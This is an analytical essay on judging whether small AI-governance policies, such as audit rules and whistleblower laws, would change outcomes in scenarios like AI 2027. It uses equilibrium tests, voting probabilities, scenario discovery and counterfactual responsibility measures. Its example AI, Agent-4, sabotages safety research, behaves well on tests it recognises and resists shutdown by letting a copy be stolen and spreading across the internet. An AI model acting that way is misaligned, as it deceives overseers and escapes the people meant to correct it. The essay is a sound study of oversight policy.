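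Finally, the outcome may be overdetermined, meaning that it has more than one sufficient cause and removing one does not prevent it. AI 2027 has one dominant American company, OpenBrain, but in the AI Futures Project's 2026 variant OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. Suppose a regulator stops OpenBrain from using Agent-4 but has no power over the other two. They reach the same point a month later, and one of them may well use its own equivalent of Agent-4.

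These problems can occur together, and solving one may leave another in place. Liability fails in AI 2027 partly because lawsuits are slow, so a supporter might propose a special court that could award damages within a week. But OpenBrain would still be two months ahead of a Chinese company that doesn't answer to American courts. An analyst can test for this by removing each problem in turn, then all of them together, and seeing when the decision changes.

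### Whether the world is in equilibrium

Asking "what happens next?" moves the story forward, but an optimistic author can answer with whatever suits the policy. The equilibrium test guards against this by requiring the author to follow every actor's incentives. The AI Futures Project gives the example of an international agreement on AI safety. Countries that would otherwise be racing are probably looking for ways to break out of it, so a scenario in which they all simply comply is incomplete.

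The group also runs tabletop exercises in which each player takes the role of a company or government and pursues its goals. It finds that the resulting scenarios are roughly in equilibrium, because someone is looking after each actor's interests. To test a marginal policy without a full exercise, one colleague could play OpenBrain's lawyer and spend an afternoon looking for ways around the rule.

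The reader who raised Donald Trump's tariffs against this test also imagined Xi Jinping insulting Trump on national television over his handling of AI. The two countries' incentives would be basically the same, but the reader was certain that American policy would shift massively. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog wrote that politicians "follow a different rationality". In this reader's view, China is clearly America's most important foreign policy challenge, but American policy, which includes a war with Iran and an intervention in Venezuela, does not seem to reflect that.

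The analyst can answer much of this objection by not treating a country as a single actor. A president wants to win elections, please supporters and avoid looking weak. A public insult affects all of these aims, even if it doesn't change the national interest. In a company, too, a chief executive, a safety researcher and an investor may want quite different things from an audit. Some behaviour will still be pure whim, which no test of incentives can predict.

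The AI Futures Project treats the test only as a sanity check, so a plan may rely on a president's irrational behaviour if its author can show why to expect it. But irrational behaviour can also ruin a policy that is in everyone's interest. An audit rule might offer companies lower insurance costs and better relations with the government, but a chief executive who despises regulators might still refuse to cooperate. The analyst should check whether irrational behaviour could make the policy fail as well as whether it could help it succeed.

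Critics have asked the same kind of question about *AI 2040* itself. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the scenario is optimistic about governments and assumes that they do what his group recommends. The test assumes that somebody adopts the policy, but not that the same people then make a series of further wise decisions. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that readers can't easily tell which events in the story are goals and which are there for realism.

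A plan may also overlook some of the people whose consent it needs. Kokotajlo suggests that China could build data centres in Canada, where the United States could quickly seize them, to make the deal easier to end without a war. Kyle Corbitt, whom thezvi also quotes, could not imagine Canadian voters allowing this, however good the economics. Thezvi thought this would not be an especially hard part of the plan if the economics worked out.

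The most detailed criticism concerns the institutions a policy creates. The critic who praised the wishlist item argued that the AI Futures Project explains at length how the United States and China would monitor and, if necessary, destroy each other's computing power, but not how they would settle disagreements before that point. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI systems that keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban this research, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. The critic saw no reason to expect wise decisions from this process, or better incentives from an intergovernmental body than from the competing companies. One of the authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, that even this loose arrangement would be much better than the status quo, and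 that they would gladly adopt a better one.

This criticism also applies to marginal policies, because many of them create a new office or give an existing one more power. Kokotajlo himself warned on the Lawfare podcast that regulators are few, may lack expertise, and may be partly bought or captured by the companies they oversee. Some officials in an audit agency may hope to work for OpenBrain at several times their current salary. If a scenario has these officials report every fault they find, its writer has to explain why they would.

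## Finding the futures in which the policy decides the outcome

If the policy does not change the default outcome, the analyst looks for a pivotal scenario, in which it does. To find one, the analyst works backwards from the default ending to a branch point, a decision or event from which clearly different outcomes could follow. The analyst then asks who made the decision, how close it was, and what small change would have changed it. This is usually quicker than altering the default scenario at random, which also tends to produce stories in which everything happens to suit the policy.

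### The vote in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, branches at a committee vote on whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. In September 2027, tests by an older model, Agent-3, show that Agent-4 does better on some safety research when random noise disturbs its workings, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Monitoring tools also pick up thoughts about deception and AI takeover. Worried researchers circulate a memo, and the safety team asks to shelve Agent-4 until they can run more tests. The managers are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

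In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House, already nervous, expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. The worried researchers ask this committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive, and that slowing down would sacrifice the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise of extra safety training and better monitoring, with almost no loss of speed.

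The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, quick fixes make the warning signs go away, and AI systems eventually kill almost everybody. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down, researchers prove that Agent-4 has been lying, and people stay in control. Two changed votes separate these endings. One changed vote would have produced a tie, and the story includes no rule for ties.

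The AI Futures Project wrote the first ending because it seemed the most plausible, then looked for the most likely way to keep humans in control from the same starting point. These numbers are therefore not a forecast, and a supporter of the audit rule can't cite the 6–4 votes as evidence that a real committee would be closely divided. There might not even be a vote. The group considers it very plausible that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4 scheming, and then there would be no memo to leak.

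### What could have moved two votes

A small policy could have an effect by weakening one of the arguments made to the committee, and the most promising one to weaken is that the evidence is inconclusive. After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who increase its expertise on the problem fivefold. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier research. The copies can no longer agree on a story, so they contradict each other, and within weeks there is enough evidence to persuade even OpenBrain's leaders to shut the system down.

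An audit rule that gave outsiders access to internal models could allow this work to happen before the vote. If two of the six members who wanted to continue held that view because the evidence was weak, that might be enough to change the outcome. But the rule would have to let auditors isolate copies of the model and question them separately. An auditor who could only read the company's own test results would see the same ambiguous evidence as the committee.

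Whistleblower protection has a limited effect in this story because somebody leaks the memo without it. It would matter more in a future where the employee fears a lawsuit and stays silent, so the public hears nothing and perhaps no committee forms. Even in the original story, protection might bring the leak forward by a few weeks and give the researchers more time to make their case.

Congress could also decide in advance who sits on such a committee. Suppose the committee would vote 6–4 to continue. Replacing two members of the majority with independent scientists who would vote to slow down makes the vote 6–4 to slow down, while adding the scientists as extra members makes it a 6–6 tie. A summary of the bill could easily omit whether the scientists replace members or join them, but that may determine whether the law changes anything.

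A later decision in the same story looks much harder to change. In November 2027, after the vote to continue, China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, and most of the American public supports negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why the country should stop when it is winning, and he nods. The president alone decides, so in principle a policy would only have to change his mind, but nothing suggests he is close to changing it. A marginal policy would probably need to take effect earlier.

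### How often one vote decides

The mathematics of voting shows how much closeness matters. Suppose a law adds an independent eleventh member to OpenBrain's committee of ten. That member's vote decides the result only if the other ten split five to five. If each of the ten votes to continue with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of an even split is

252 × *p*⁵ × (1 − *p*)⁵

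where 252 is the number of ways to choose the five members who vote to continue.

| Chance that each member votes to continue | Chance that the eleventh vote decides |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 20.1% |
| 70% | 10.3% |
| 80% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.15% |

The extra seat can matter even if the committee is not evenly balanced. If each member has a 60 per cent chance of voting for the same side, the seat keeps most of its value, but at 80 per cent it loses nine-tenths of it. In both endings of AI 2027 the ten members split 6–4, so an eleventh member would not have changed either result.

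A policy that improves the evidence can have a larger effect because it influences every member at once. Like other small policies, it matters most when the decision is already close. Suppose an auditor's report makes each of eleven members ten percentage points more likely to vote for slowing down. If each had a 50 per cent chance of doing so before, the report raises the chance of a majority from 50 to 75 per cent. If each had only a 20 per cent chance, the report raises the chance of a majority from about 1 per cent to about 8.

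A vote can be hard to predict without being close, however, because members who hear the same briefing and read the same newspapers tend to move together. Suppose the briefing is equally likely to go well or badly. If it goes well, each member has an 80 per cent chance of voting to slow down; if it goes badly, each has an 80 per cent chance of voting to continue. Before the briefing, each member is equally likely to vote either way, and nobody can predict the result. Yet the eleventh vote decides the outcome only 2.6 per cent of the time, because one side nearly always wins comfortably. In this case, a policy that changes the briefing is worth far more than one that adds a seat.

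### Searching many futures by computer

Working backwards examines one story at a time, so it can miss futures that nobody has thought of. Robust decision making uses computer models to search more systematically. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) applies it to sustainable development, and proposes examining a vast range of plausible futures and choosing near-term actions that would work across them. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes the aim as using computation to make better decisions rather than better predictions.

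The analyst starts with a model of the problem and a list of uncertain factors, such as prices and growth rates. The analyst then simulates the policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of these factors and marks the futures in which the policy misses its goal. An algorithm looks for a few simple conditions that most of the marked futures share. Ben Bryant and Robert Lempert introduced this last step, called scenario discovery, in 2010. To test a marginal policy, the analyst would run every future twice, with and without the policy, and mark the futures in which the result differs.

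Coverage and density measure how well a set of conditions describes the marked futures. Coverage is the share of all marked futures that meet the conditions. Density is the share of marked futures among those that meet the conditions. If the conditions for the audit rule had low coverage, the rule would also matter in many futures outside them. If the conditions had low density, the rule would usually make no difference even when they held.

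In their example, Bryant and Lempert looked for futures in which a proposed American requirement for renewable energy would be unusually expensive. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, reruns their data with slightly different numerical results. The data cover 882 simulated futures with nine uncertain factors, and 89 of the futures, about 10 per cent, are marked as unusually expensive. The algorithm begins with all 882 and repeatedly cuts away a slice along one factor. As it continues, marked futures make up a larger share of what is left, but some of them are also cut away.

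| Conditions | Futures that meet them | Marked futures among these | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |
| 4 | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| 3 | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |

Every future that meets all six conditions is expensive, but almost half of the expensive futures don't meet them. The tutorial uses four conditions instead, then drops one because it is not statistically significant. In the remaining three, biomass (plant material used for fuel) is in short supply, the fallback source of it is expensive, and demand responds little to price. The algorithm found no adequate second set of conditions for the other 21 expensive futures.

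The algorithm can also find patterns that arose by chance in the particular runs. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) lists this overfitting among the algorithm's drawbacks, and recommends discarding any set with a condition that isn't statistically significant. Another check is to repeat the search on different samples of the data. When EMA Workbench ran ten such searches, the three final conditions appeared every time.

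A density of 72 per cent means that the policy is expensive in 72 per cent of the simulated futures that meet the conditions. The probability that it will be expensive under those conditions may be different, because some of these futures may be far more likely than others. The search identifies the conditions that matter, but the analyst still has to judge how likely they are.

### What AI governance lacks

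Energy models can calculate a policy's cost from the supply of biomass and a few prices, but AI governance has no accepted model for calculating whether people stay in control given a law, a two-month lead and a divided committee. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, describes a partial attempt, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks* by Clarke and colleagues. It maps 26 factors that affect the chance of an existential catastrophe, along with the factors that influence each of them, so an analyst can represent a policy as a change to one factor. Convergence Analysis considers it fragile because a diagram of causes and effects is unlikely to capture events this complex and unprecedented.

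Without a model, people have to judge each future themselves, and the number of futures grows quickly as factors are added. GO-Science's six uncertainties, with five levels each, allow 15,625 combinations, and GO-Science wrote up five of them. Ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need more than 18 years without a break, and twice as long to judge each with and without the policy.

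According to Convergence Analysis, reasoning through the combinations by hand usually stops being practical at around four to six factors. Hua and Belfield reached that limit in a study of how well the EU could enforce competition law as AI develops. Their factors allowed 486 combinations, so they mostly examined one factor at a time. This is a serious drawback when looking for pivotal scenarios, because a factor may matter only in combination with another. For example, the outcome may change only if a regulator can hold back a model and the leading company is more than two months ahead.

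Kilian and colleagues used 14 factors, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. They asked experts to forecast each factor, then used a computer to find four scenarios that best captured the clusters in the answers. These clusters show which futures experts expect, but the futures in which an audit rule matters may not be among them.

A good model would make the number of combinations much less of an obstacle. The energy example's nine factors would have almost two million combinations with five values each, yet 882 runs were enough to find three useful conditions. More computing power therefore won't help much until somebody can model how companies and governments react to each other.

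Games in which people play the companies and governments can partly replace a model. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures, run over four years. The advantage of such games is that people may react in ways no modeller would have thought of. But 43 games can cover only a tiny part of the possibilities. The analyst also cannot replay a game with only the policy removed, because the same players would remember what happened the first time.

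A more modest search is possible by hand. For the audit rule and the vote on Agent-4, the analyst could choose four yes-or-no conditions:

- auditors can examine models that the company uses only internally
- their tests can tell a deceptive model from an honest one
- the committee is closely divided
- slowing down does not hand the lead to a more dangerous system

Four such conditions give 16 combinations, few enough to judge each one with and without the rule in an afternoon. The rule may turn out to improve the outcome only when all four conditions hold. That combination could be much more or much less likely than one in sixteen, but the rule's supporters now know they need to argue that all four conditions could hold together.

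### What else is true when the policy matters

Futures in which a small policy decides the outcome differ from typical futures, and the differences can affect which policy is best. "The Swing Voter's Curse" (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) makes a similar point about elections. A vote matters only when it decides the result, so a voter should consider what must be true in that case.

Suppose OpenBrain's committee had three members. A researcher knows whether Agent-4 is safe and votes accordingly. An executive always votes to continue. An official has seen no evidence but believes there is a 70 per cent chance that Agent-4 is safe, and so is inclined to continue. If Agent-4 is safe, the researcher and the executive both vote to continue, and the official's vote makes no difference. The official's vote matters only if the researcher votes to stop, which happens only when Agent-4 is dangerous.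 The official should therefore vote to stop, despite believing that Agent-4 is probably safe.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's best-known result is that uninformed voters may prefer to abstain even when voting takes no effort. If an uninformed vote decides the election, it may well override the votes of people who know more.

The same reasoning applies to designing a policy. Suppose that in 30 per cent of futures each of the committee's ten members has a 50 per cent chance of voting to continue, and that in the other 70 per cent each has an 80 per cent chance. The eleventh vote decides the outcome 24.6 per cent of the time in the first group and 2.6 per cent in the second. About 80 per cent of the futures in which that vote is decisive therefore come from the first group, although that group is much smaller.

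Suppose Congress has to choose between an audit rule with heavy fines for companies that hide information and one that gives the committee a clear answer within two weeks. In the most likely future, the company is determined to continue, and neither version is likely to change the decision. An audit can change it in futures where several committee members are already willing to stop and mainly need to know soon whether Agent-4 is dangerous. The faster audit may therefore be the better policy even if most companies would ignore it, though an analyst who focuses on the most likely future might choose the fines.

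However, a policy also has costs in futures where it doesn't change the outcome. If the faster audit required every developer to keep its models ready for inspection all year, the expense could outweigh the benefit of the audit from the few futures where the vote is close.

A close vote also means that the members disagree about the evidence. Readers of AI 2027 know that Agent-4 does not share OpenBrain's aims because the narrator tells them. The committee does not know this, and the four or five members who vote to continue may be sensible people who have looked at the same memo as the others. In some pivotal futures they will be right to continue. A supporter who assumes that the policy prevents a disaster whenever it changes the result will count those futures in its favor, when they should count against it.

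### When the policy tips the outcome the wrong way

Robust decision making was developed as a way of finding failures, so it already includes a search for harmful futures. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, describe scenario discovery as defining scenarios by the futures in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals. For a marginal policy, the analyst can mark each future as better, worse or unchanged under the policy. If the audit rule improves 8 per cent of futures and worsens 5 per cent, it is pivotal in 13 per cent. That total includes the futures the rule makes worse, so treating it as the benefit would be badly misleading.

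The most obvious danger of the audit rule is a false all-clear. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the tests meant to catch Agent-4 misbehaving are shorter and simpler than its daily work, so it recognises them and behaves well. An outside auditor who used the same kind of test would report that Agent-4 is safe. If that report made each member of an evenly divided committee of eleven ten percentage points less likely to vote for slowing down, the chance of a slowdown would fall from 50 to 25 per cent, and an accurate report that made each member ten points more likely to do so would raise it by the same amount.

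An accurate report can also do harm if it warns the AI before anyone is ready to contain it. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 variant, Agent-4 prepares for a possible shutdown and acts once the memo circulates. In early October, it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. Later that month, after a week of testing, the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down. By then it has an ally in DeepCent's own AI, and in November it spreads copies of itself across the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments, more than a dozen of which begin using it. Iran attacks an American-owned data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response. The AI systems then settle for a deal that leaves humans in control of Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe.

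This variant does not show that the shutdown was a mistake. It ends much better for humans than the AI 2027 ending in which the committee votes to continue, and it has no version in which OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. The AI Futures Project also gave the variant more leading American companies and a somewhat more competent US government, and made it slightly easier to give an AI the intended aims. A fair test would change only the report or its timing.

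But Kokotajlo admits that Agent-4's quiet shutdown was a flaw in the more hopeful ending of AI 2027. Supporters of the audit rule should therefore write at least one scenario in which the audit report is correct and the committee votes to stop, but the AI has already escaped. They may decide that auditors should isolate a suspicious model before telling the company about it.

Slowing down can also help a more dangerous competitor. In the hopeful ending, OpenBrain loses its lead because of the vote to slow down. The president restores it by shutting down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent. DeepCent is relying on a system that probably has the wrong aims too. The AI Futures Project notes that the consolidation works politically and legally because the companies'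 leaders cooperate and don't sue. If one sued and a court blocked the transfer for six months, the same vote could let DeepCent's system win.

Even when the vote prevents loss of control, it may make another outcome worse. The enlarged committee ends up directing the most powerful AI in the world, and some of its members fantasise about using it to take over. China considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. An analyst mainly concerned with concentrated power or war could find that an audit rule that saves humanity from Agent-4 in one future does serious damage in another.

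Supporters of a rule tend to think of helpful futures first, so it makes sense to ask an opponent to write the harmful ones, starting from the same branch point. Comparing the two sets can also improve the policy. If the AI fools the auditor in most of the harmful futures, the rule could require tests that the AI can't distinguish from its ordinary work, and perhaps should not pass until such tests exist.

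## Measuring how far those futures depart from the default

A pivotal scenario is weak support for a policy if the analyst had to change much of the default scenario to reach it. The AI Futures Project's footnote raises the question of how much the default had to be changed, but it gives no way to measure this. An analyst could count the changes, estimate how likely they are, or judge whether changes of that kind could plausibly happen. These measures can give different results, so it helps to try them all on the same example.

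### A law to protect whistleblowers

Suppose Congress makes it illegal for an AI company to fire or sue an employee who reports a danger to the government. The default future is AI 2027, in the ending where OpenBrain's committee votes to keep using Agent-4 and people lose control. In that ending, an employee leaks the memo about Agent-4 in October 2027 even without legal protection, so the law does not change the vote.

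The analyst could make the law decide the outcome by changing three things:

- Nobody dares to reveal the memo without protection, but one employee would report it with protection.
- A federal agency has the power to stop a company from using a model internally.
- The head of that agency is more worried about Agent-4 than about DeepCent.

In the agency scenario, with the law, the employee reports the memo and the agency orders OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4. Without the law, the agency hears nothing and OpenBrain keeps using it.

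A second pivotal scenario, the summit scenario, needs only one change. The American and Chinese leaders happen to meet at the end of September, and both would agree to a pause if they knew about Agent-4. With the law, an employee reports the danger a week before the meeting, whereas without it the memo leaks in October as before, after the opportunity has passed.

### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, wanted to compare causes that most definitions treat as all-or-nothing. They define a factor's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

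1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any of the six winning voters could have reversed the result alone. No other changes are needed, so each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people have to switch sides before any single vote matters, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. Something that is not a cause at all scores 0.

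The formula applies only to facts that hold in the situation under study, and the whistleblower law does not exist in the default future, so the analyst can instead ask how far the law's absence is responsible for the loss of control. The agency scenario needs three changes, which gives 1/4, and the summit scenario needs one, which gives 1/2. The definition uses the smallest number of changes, so the score is 1/2.

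The definition also requires that the changes don't prevent the outcome by themselves. Suppose the analyst kept the powerful agency and its worried head but forgot to make the employees afraid. The memo would then leak in October, the agency would act on it, and OpenBrain would stop using Agent-4 with or without the law. The agency's power, not the law, would have prevented the disaster. This mistake is easy to make because the story includes the law and ends well.

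Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition". He points out that the scores don't behave like probabilities, since the scores of the six winning voters in the 6–5 election add up to 6. The formula also treats all changes as equal, so an employee being more cautious counts as much as a diplomatic breakthrough.

One alternative he mentions is 1/2ᵏ, which falls faster as the number of changes grows and would give the agency scenario a score of 1/8. Another is to give each change a weight and divide 1 by one plus the sum of the weights. If the agency's new power had a weight of 4 and the other two changes had weights of 1 each, the agency scenario would score 1/7. But somebody has to choose these weights, and the most sensible basis is how unlikely each change is.

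### Comparing probabilities

A more direct approach is to divide each departure's probability by that of the default step it replaces, then multiply the ratios. Steps that are the same in both stories cancel out, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate the probability of either whole story. The table shows this calculation for the agency scenario, using invented numbers.

| Step | Default future | Agency scenario | Ratio |
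|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Somebody leaks the memo without protection: 70% | Somebody reports it only with protection: 20% | 2/7 |
| Agency | Has no power over internal use: 80% | Can stop internal use: 20% | 1/4 |
| Head of the agency | Worries more about DeepCent: 60% | Worries more about Agent-4: 40% | 2/3 |

In the remaining 10 per cent of cases at the first step, all the employees stay silent even with protection. Multiplying the three ratios gives 1/21, so the agency scenario is 21 times less likely than the default.

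For the summit scenario, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the two leaders meet at the right time and are ready to agree. The ratio is then 1/99. The agency scenario is nearly five times as likely, although it needs three departures instead of one. When counting departures and comparing probabilities give different rankings, the probabilities are the better guide, because a single departure can be very unlikely.

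The count is still useful as a warning, because people often overestimate such probabilities and each extra departure gives them another chance to do so.

Chockler and Halpern combine the count with probabilities in what they call the degree of blame, the expected degree of responsibility given what someone knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as the others to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

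If an analyst with several default futures averaged the law's scores in the same way, the result would overstate the law's chance of deciding the outcome. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a default in which the law decides the outcome without any further changes, and a 90 per cent chance of one in which it needs one change. The average score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/2, or 0.55, but the law has only a 10 per cent chance of deciding the outcome. The other 0.45 comes from futures in which the law would make no difference without another change.

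### Judging the kind of change

Historians face a similar problem when they ask how the past could have gone differently. The blog post *try and say things that have a reasonable chance of being true* gives the example of whether the First World War would have happened if nobody had shot Archduke Ferdinand. For such questions, *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) recommends the minimal-rewrite rule, which is to change as little of known history as possible. Making the assassin miss requires changing the path of a bullet, while removing Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia requires changing decades of politics, even though both changes take only one sentence to describe.

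In the whistleblower example, making a few employees more cautious is a small rewrite. Giving an agency power over internal models is a much larger one, because Congress would have to pass a law that the companies would probably fight. Adding a summit in September is a small change by itself, but making leaders ready to pause would remove much of the rivalry that drives the plot.

Helen Zhao, in *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule*, suggests that historians use the rule because it blocks stories about "non-modular" systems. In a modular system, we can change one part and leave the rest alone, as when we replace a light bulb. Politics often isn't modular. If Congress gives an agency power over internal models, it may well be responding to a serious accident, which would probably also affect OpenBrain's security, its employees' willingness to speak and China's plans. So the analyst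 can't insert the powerful agency into September 2027 and keep everything else the same.

*The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* (Fernandes, 2024) proposes that, to judge what would follow from a change, we rewind the world to a time when the change had a reasonable probability of coming about. We then ask how probable the result is, given the change. For the cautious employee, the analyst might rewind by a week, which leaves nearly all of AI 2027 intact. For the powerful agency, the analyst might have to go back to early 2026 and reconsider everything that happens afterwards. The length of the rewind is another rough measure of how much of the default survives.

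A future also departs further from the default if it requires an actor to behave against its incentives. An employee who stays silent for fear of a lawsuit is following incentives. The head of the agency is a harder case, because stopping Agent-4 may hand the lead to China and end the official's career. But the whistleblower law changes this incentive somewhat, because an official who ignores an employee's written report can't claim ignorance after a disaster. The law's supporters can therefore argue that this departure is smaller than it looks. The summit scenario has a more serious problem, since each government would have a reason to promise a pause and continue in secret.

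A stricter approach would exclude abnormal scenarios. Halpern discusses an example in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in somebody's coffee, but the assassin has a change of heart and never adds the poison, so the victim survives. The antidote would have mattered if the assassin had added the poison. Because that is only one change, the simple count gives the antidote a responsibility of 1/2 for the survival. Most people would say the antidote had nothing to do with the survival. The refined definition gives the same result, because it considers only possibilities at least as normal as what actually happened.

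This is sensible for deciding who saved the victim, but not for deciding whether bodyguards should carry antidotes. They carry them for the abnormal case, and many AI safety policies have the same purpose. Halpern also concedes that the refined definition gives modellers a lot of freedom, since they can rule out any cause through their choice of what counts as normal. For example, an opponent of the whistleblower law could call the powerful agency abnormal and declare the law useless without estimating anything.

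### Why a distant scenario can still matter

A policy can be worth having even if each future in which it matters is much less likely than the default, because the default itself is usually unlikely and there are many more ways to depart from it than to follow it exactly.

Suppose a default future has 20 steps, each of which has a 90 per cent chance of happening as described, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. A particular future with two departures, say at steps 7 and 12, has a probability of 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², or 0.15 per cent, which makes it 81 times less likely than the default. But there are 190 ways to choose two steps out of 20, so the chance of exactly two departures is 29 per cent.

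| Departures | Ways to choose the steps | Likelihood of each, compared with the default | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 12% |
| 1 | 20 | 1/9 | 27% |
| 2 | 190 | 1/81 | 29% |
| 3 | 1,140 | 1/729 | 19% |
| 4 | 4,845 | 1/6,561 | 9% |
| 5 or more | 1,042,380 | 1/59,049 or less | 4% |

The exact default is the most likely single future, but there is an 88 per cent chance that something else happens. How much a policy matters therefore depends on the total probability of all the futures in which it is pivotal. A policy that is pivotal in only one of the futures with a single departure has a 1.4 per cent chance of deciding the outcome. One that is pivotal in 40 of the 190 futures with two departures has a 6 per cent chance, although each of those futures is further from the default.

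Many differences from the default are also irrelevant to the policy. Suppose the whistleblower law is pivotal whenever steps 7 and 12 both go differently. The scenario its supporters wrote down, in which only those two steps change, has a probability of 0.15 per cent. But the law would work just as well if DeepCent also opened a data centre a month late, or if a different senator led the hearings. If none of the other 18 steps affects it, the law has a 1 per cent chance of deciding the outcome, almost seven times the probability of that scenario. If ten separate pairs of steps could each make the law pivotal, the chance would be nearly 10 per cent.

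This calculation can also support scepticism about a policy. The 29 per cent covers every future with two departures from the default, and the policy may matter in none of them. An unpredictable future is therefore not enough to show that the policy will probably matter. Supporters have to identify the steps that would let it change the outcome and show that there are enough ways to reach them.

Asking how far the default would have to change to produce each future is useful because reliable probabilities for those futures are hard to estimate, and because critics can see from a list of departures which claims to dispute. If the analyst had reliable probabilities for all the relevant futures, the question would add very little.

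### How the story is divided

The number of departures depends on how finely the analyst divides the scenario. "The agency has the power to stop internal use" can count as one departure, but it requires Congress to pass the law, the agency to hire people who can enforce it, and the courts to uphold it. If the analyst counts those three steps separately, the same agency scenario has five departures instead of three, and the responsibility formula gives 1/6 instead of 1/4.

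Halpern shows the same effect in an election where one voter controls eight votes and another controls three, and both support the winner. If each must cast all their votes for one candidate, the smaller voter can't affect the result and has a responsibility of 0. If they can split their votes, the larger voter might divide them 4–4, making the smaller voter's three votes decisive. That split is one change, so the smaller voter's responsibility rises to 1/2. It would still be 1/2 if the larger voter controlled 1,000 votes and the smaller voter just one.

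Probabilities work better here, provided the analyst estimates each part assuming the earlier parts have happened. For example, Congress might have a 50 per cent chance of passing the law. If it does, the agency might have an 80 per cent chance of hiring the right people, and if that happens too, the courts might have a 50 per cent chance of upholding the law. The agency would then have a 20 per cent chance of ending up with the power, as before.

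However, the comparison with the default still depends on how detailed the default is. The agency lacks the power in 80 per cent of futures, including the 50 per cent of all futures in which Congress never passed the law. If the default is only that the agency lacks the power, the ratio is 20 to 80. If the default is that Congress never passed the law, the ratio is 20 to 50, and the same pivotal scenario looks 1.6 times as likely relative to the default. Adding detail makes the default less likely, so every other scenario looks more likely by comparison. This is another reason to rely on the total probability of the pivotal futures, which doesn't depend on how the default is described.

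### Departures that come together

Simply multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the departures are independent, which they rarely are. On the invented numbers above, the three conditions of the agency scenario hold together 1.6 per cent of the time (20 per cent × 20 per cent × 40 per cent). But an accident that led Congress to give the agency its power would probably worry the head of the agency too. If the chance that the head is worried rises from 40 to 80 per cent when the agency has the power, the combined probability doubles to 3.2 per cent.

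The same accident could also make employees bold enough to leak the memo without protection, because they see that the public is on their side. If the chance that they need the law to speak up falls from 20 to 5 per cent in these futures, the total is 0.8 per cent, half the original figure. The governments most likely to act on a warning may also be the ones that need a whistleblower law least, because they would hear the warning anyway. An analyst who treated the conditions as independent would miss this.

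Dependence also changes the probabilities in the 20-step example. All the steps may rest on a common assumption, such as how quickly AI can improve itself. Suppose the analyst is equally likely to be right or wrong about this, and each step has a 99 per cent chance of following the default if the analyst is right and an 81 per cent chance if not. The average is still 90 per cent. But the chance that every step follows the default rises from 12 to 42 per cent, the chance of exactly two departures falls from 29 to 9 per cent, and the chance of five or more rises from 4 to 16 per cent. When steps depend on each other this strongly, small adjustments to the default cover less of what might happen, and the analyst should spend more time on a completely different default.

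### Grand plans

A grand plan usually involves many more departures from the default than a marginal policy, because it requires governments to do many things they otherwise wouldn't. Not all of these should count against the plan. The test assumes that somebody adopts the policy, so if *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China inspect each other's data centres, the inspections are not a departure. So the analyst has to know which events in a plan are recommendations, which are expected results of those recommendations, and which are good luck.

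Critics complain that *AI 2040* leaves this unclear. Richard Ngo, who helped critique and improve the plan before its release, makes this complaint in his essay "Selective Optimism". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, Ngo describes the scenario as an "optimistic forecast". For example, people hand over power to AI systems at the end of the story faster than Ngo would prefer, and Mowshowitz writes that the authors would also prefer a slower handover. A reader who took the pace of the handover as part of the recommendation would therefore have misunderstood them.

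*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the same question about the Consortium, the group of countries that directs AI development in the story. The Consortium keeps AI systems that are good at AI research away from the public, and at one point it pauses AI progress altogether. The critic can't tell whether the authors predict that a group dominated by powerful countries would make such wise decisions, or merely hope so. If they predict it, they need to explain why the members' incentives would lead to these decisions. If they only hope for it, each wise decision is a departure from the default with its own probability.

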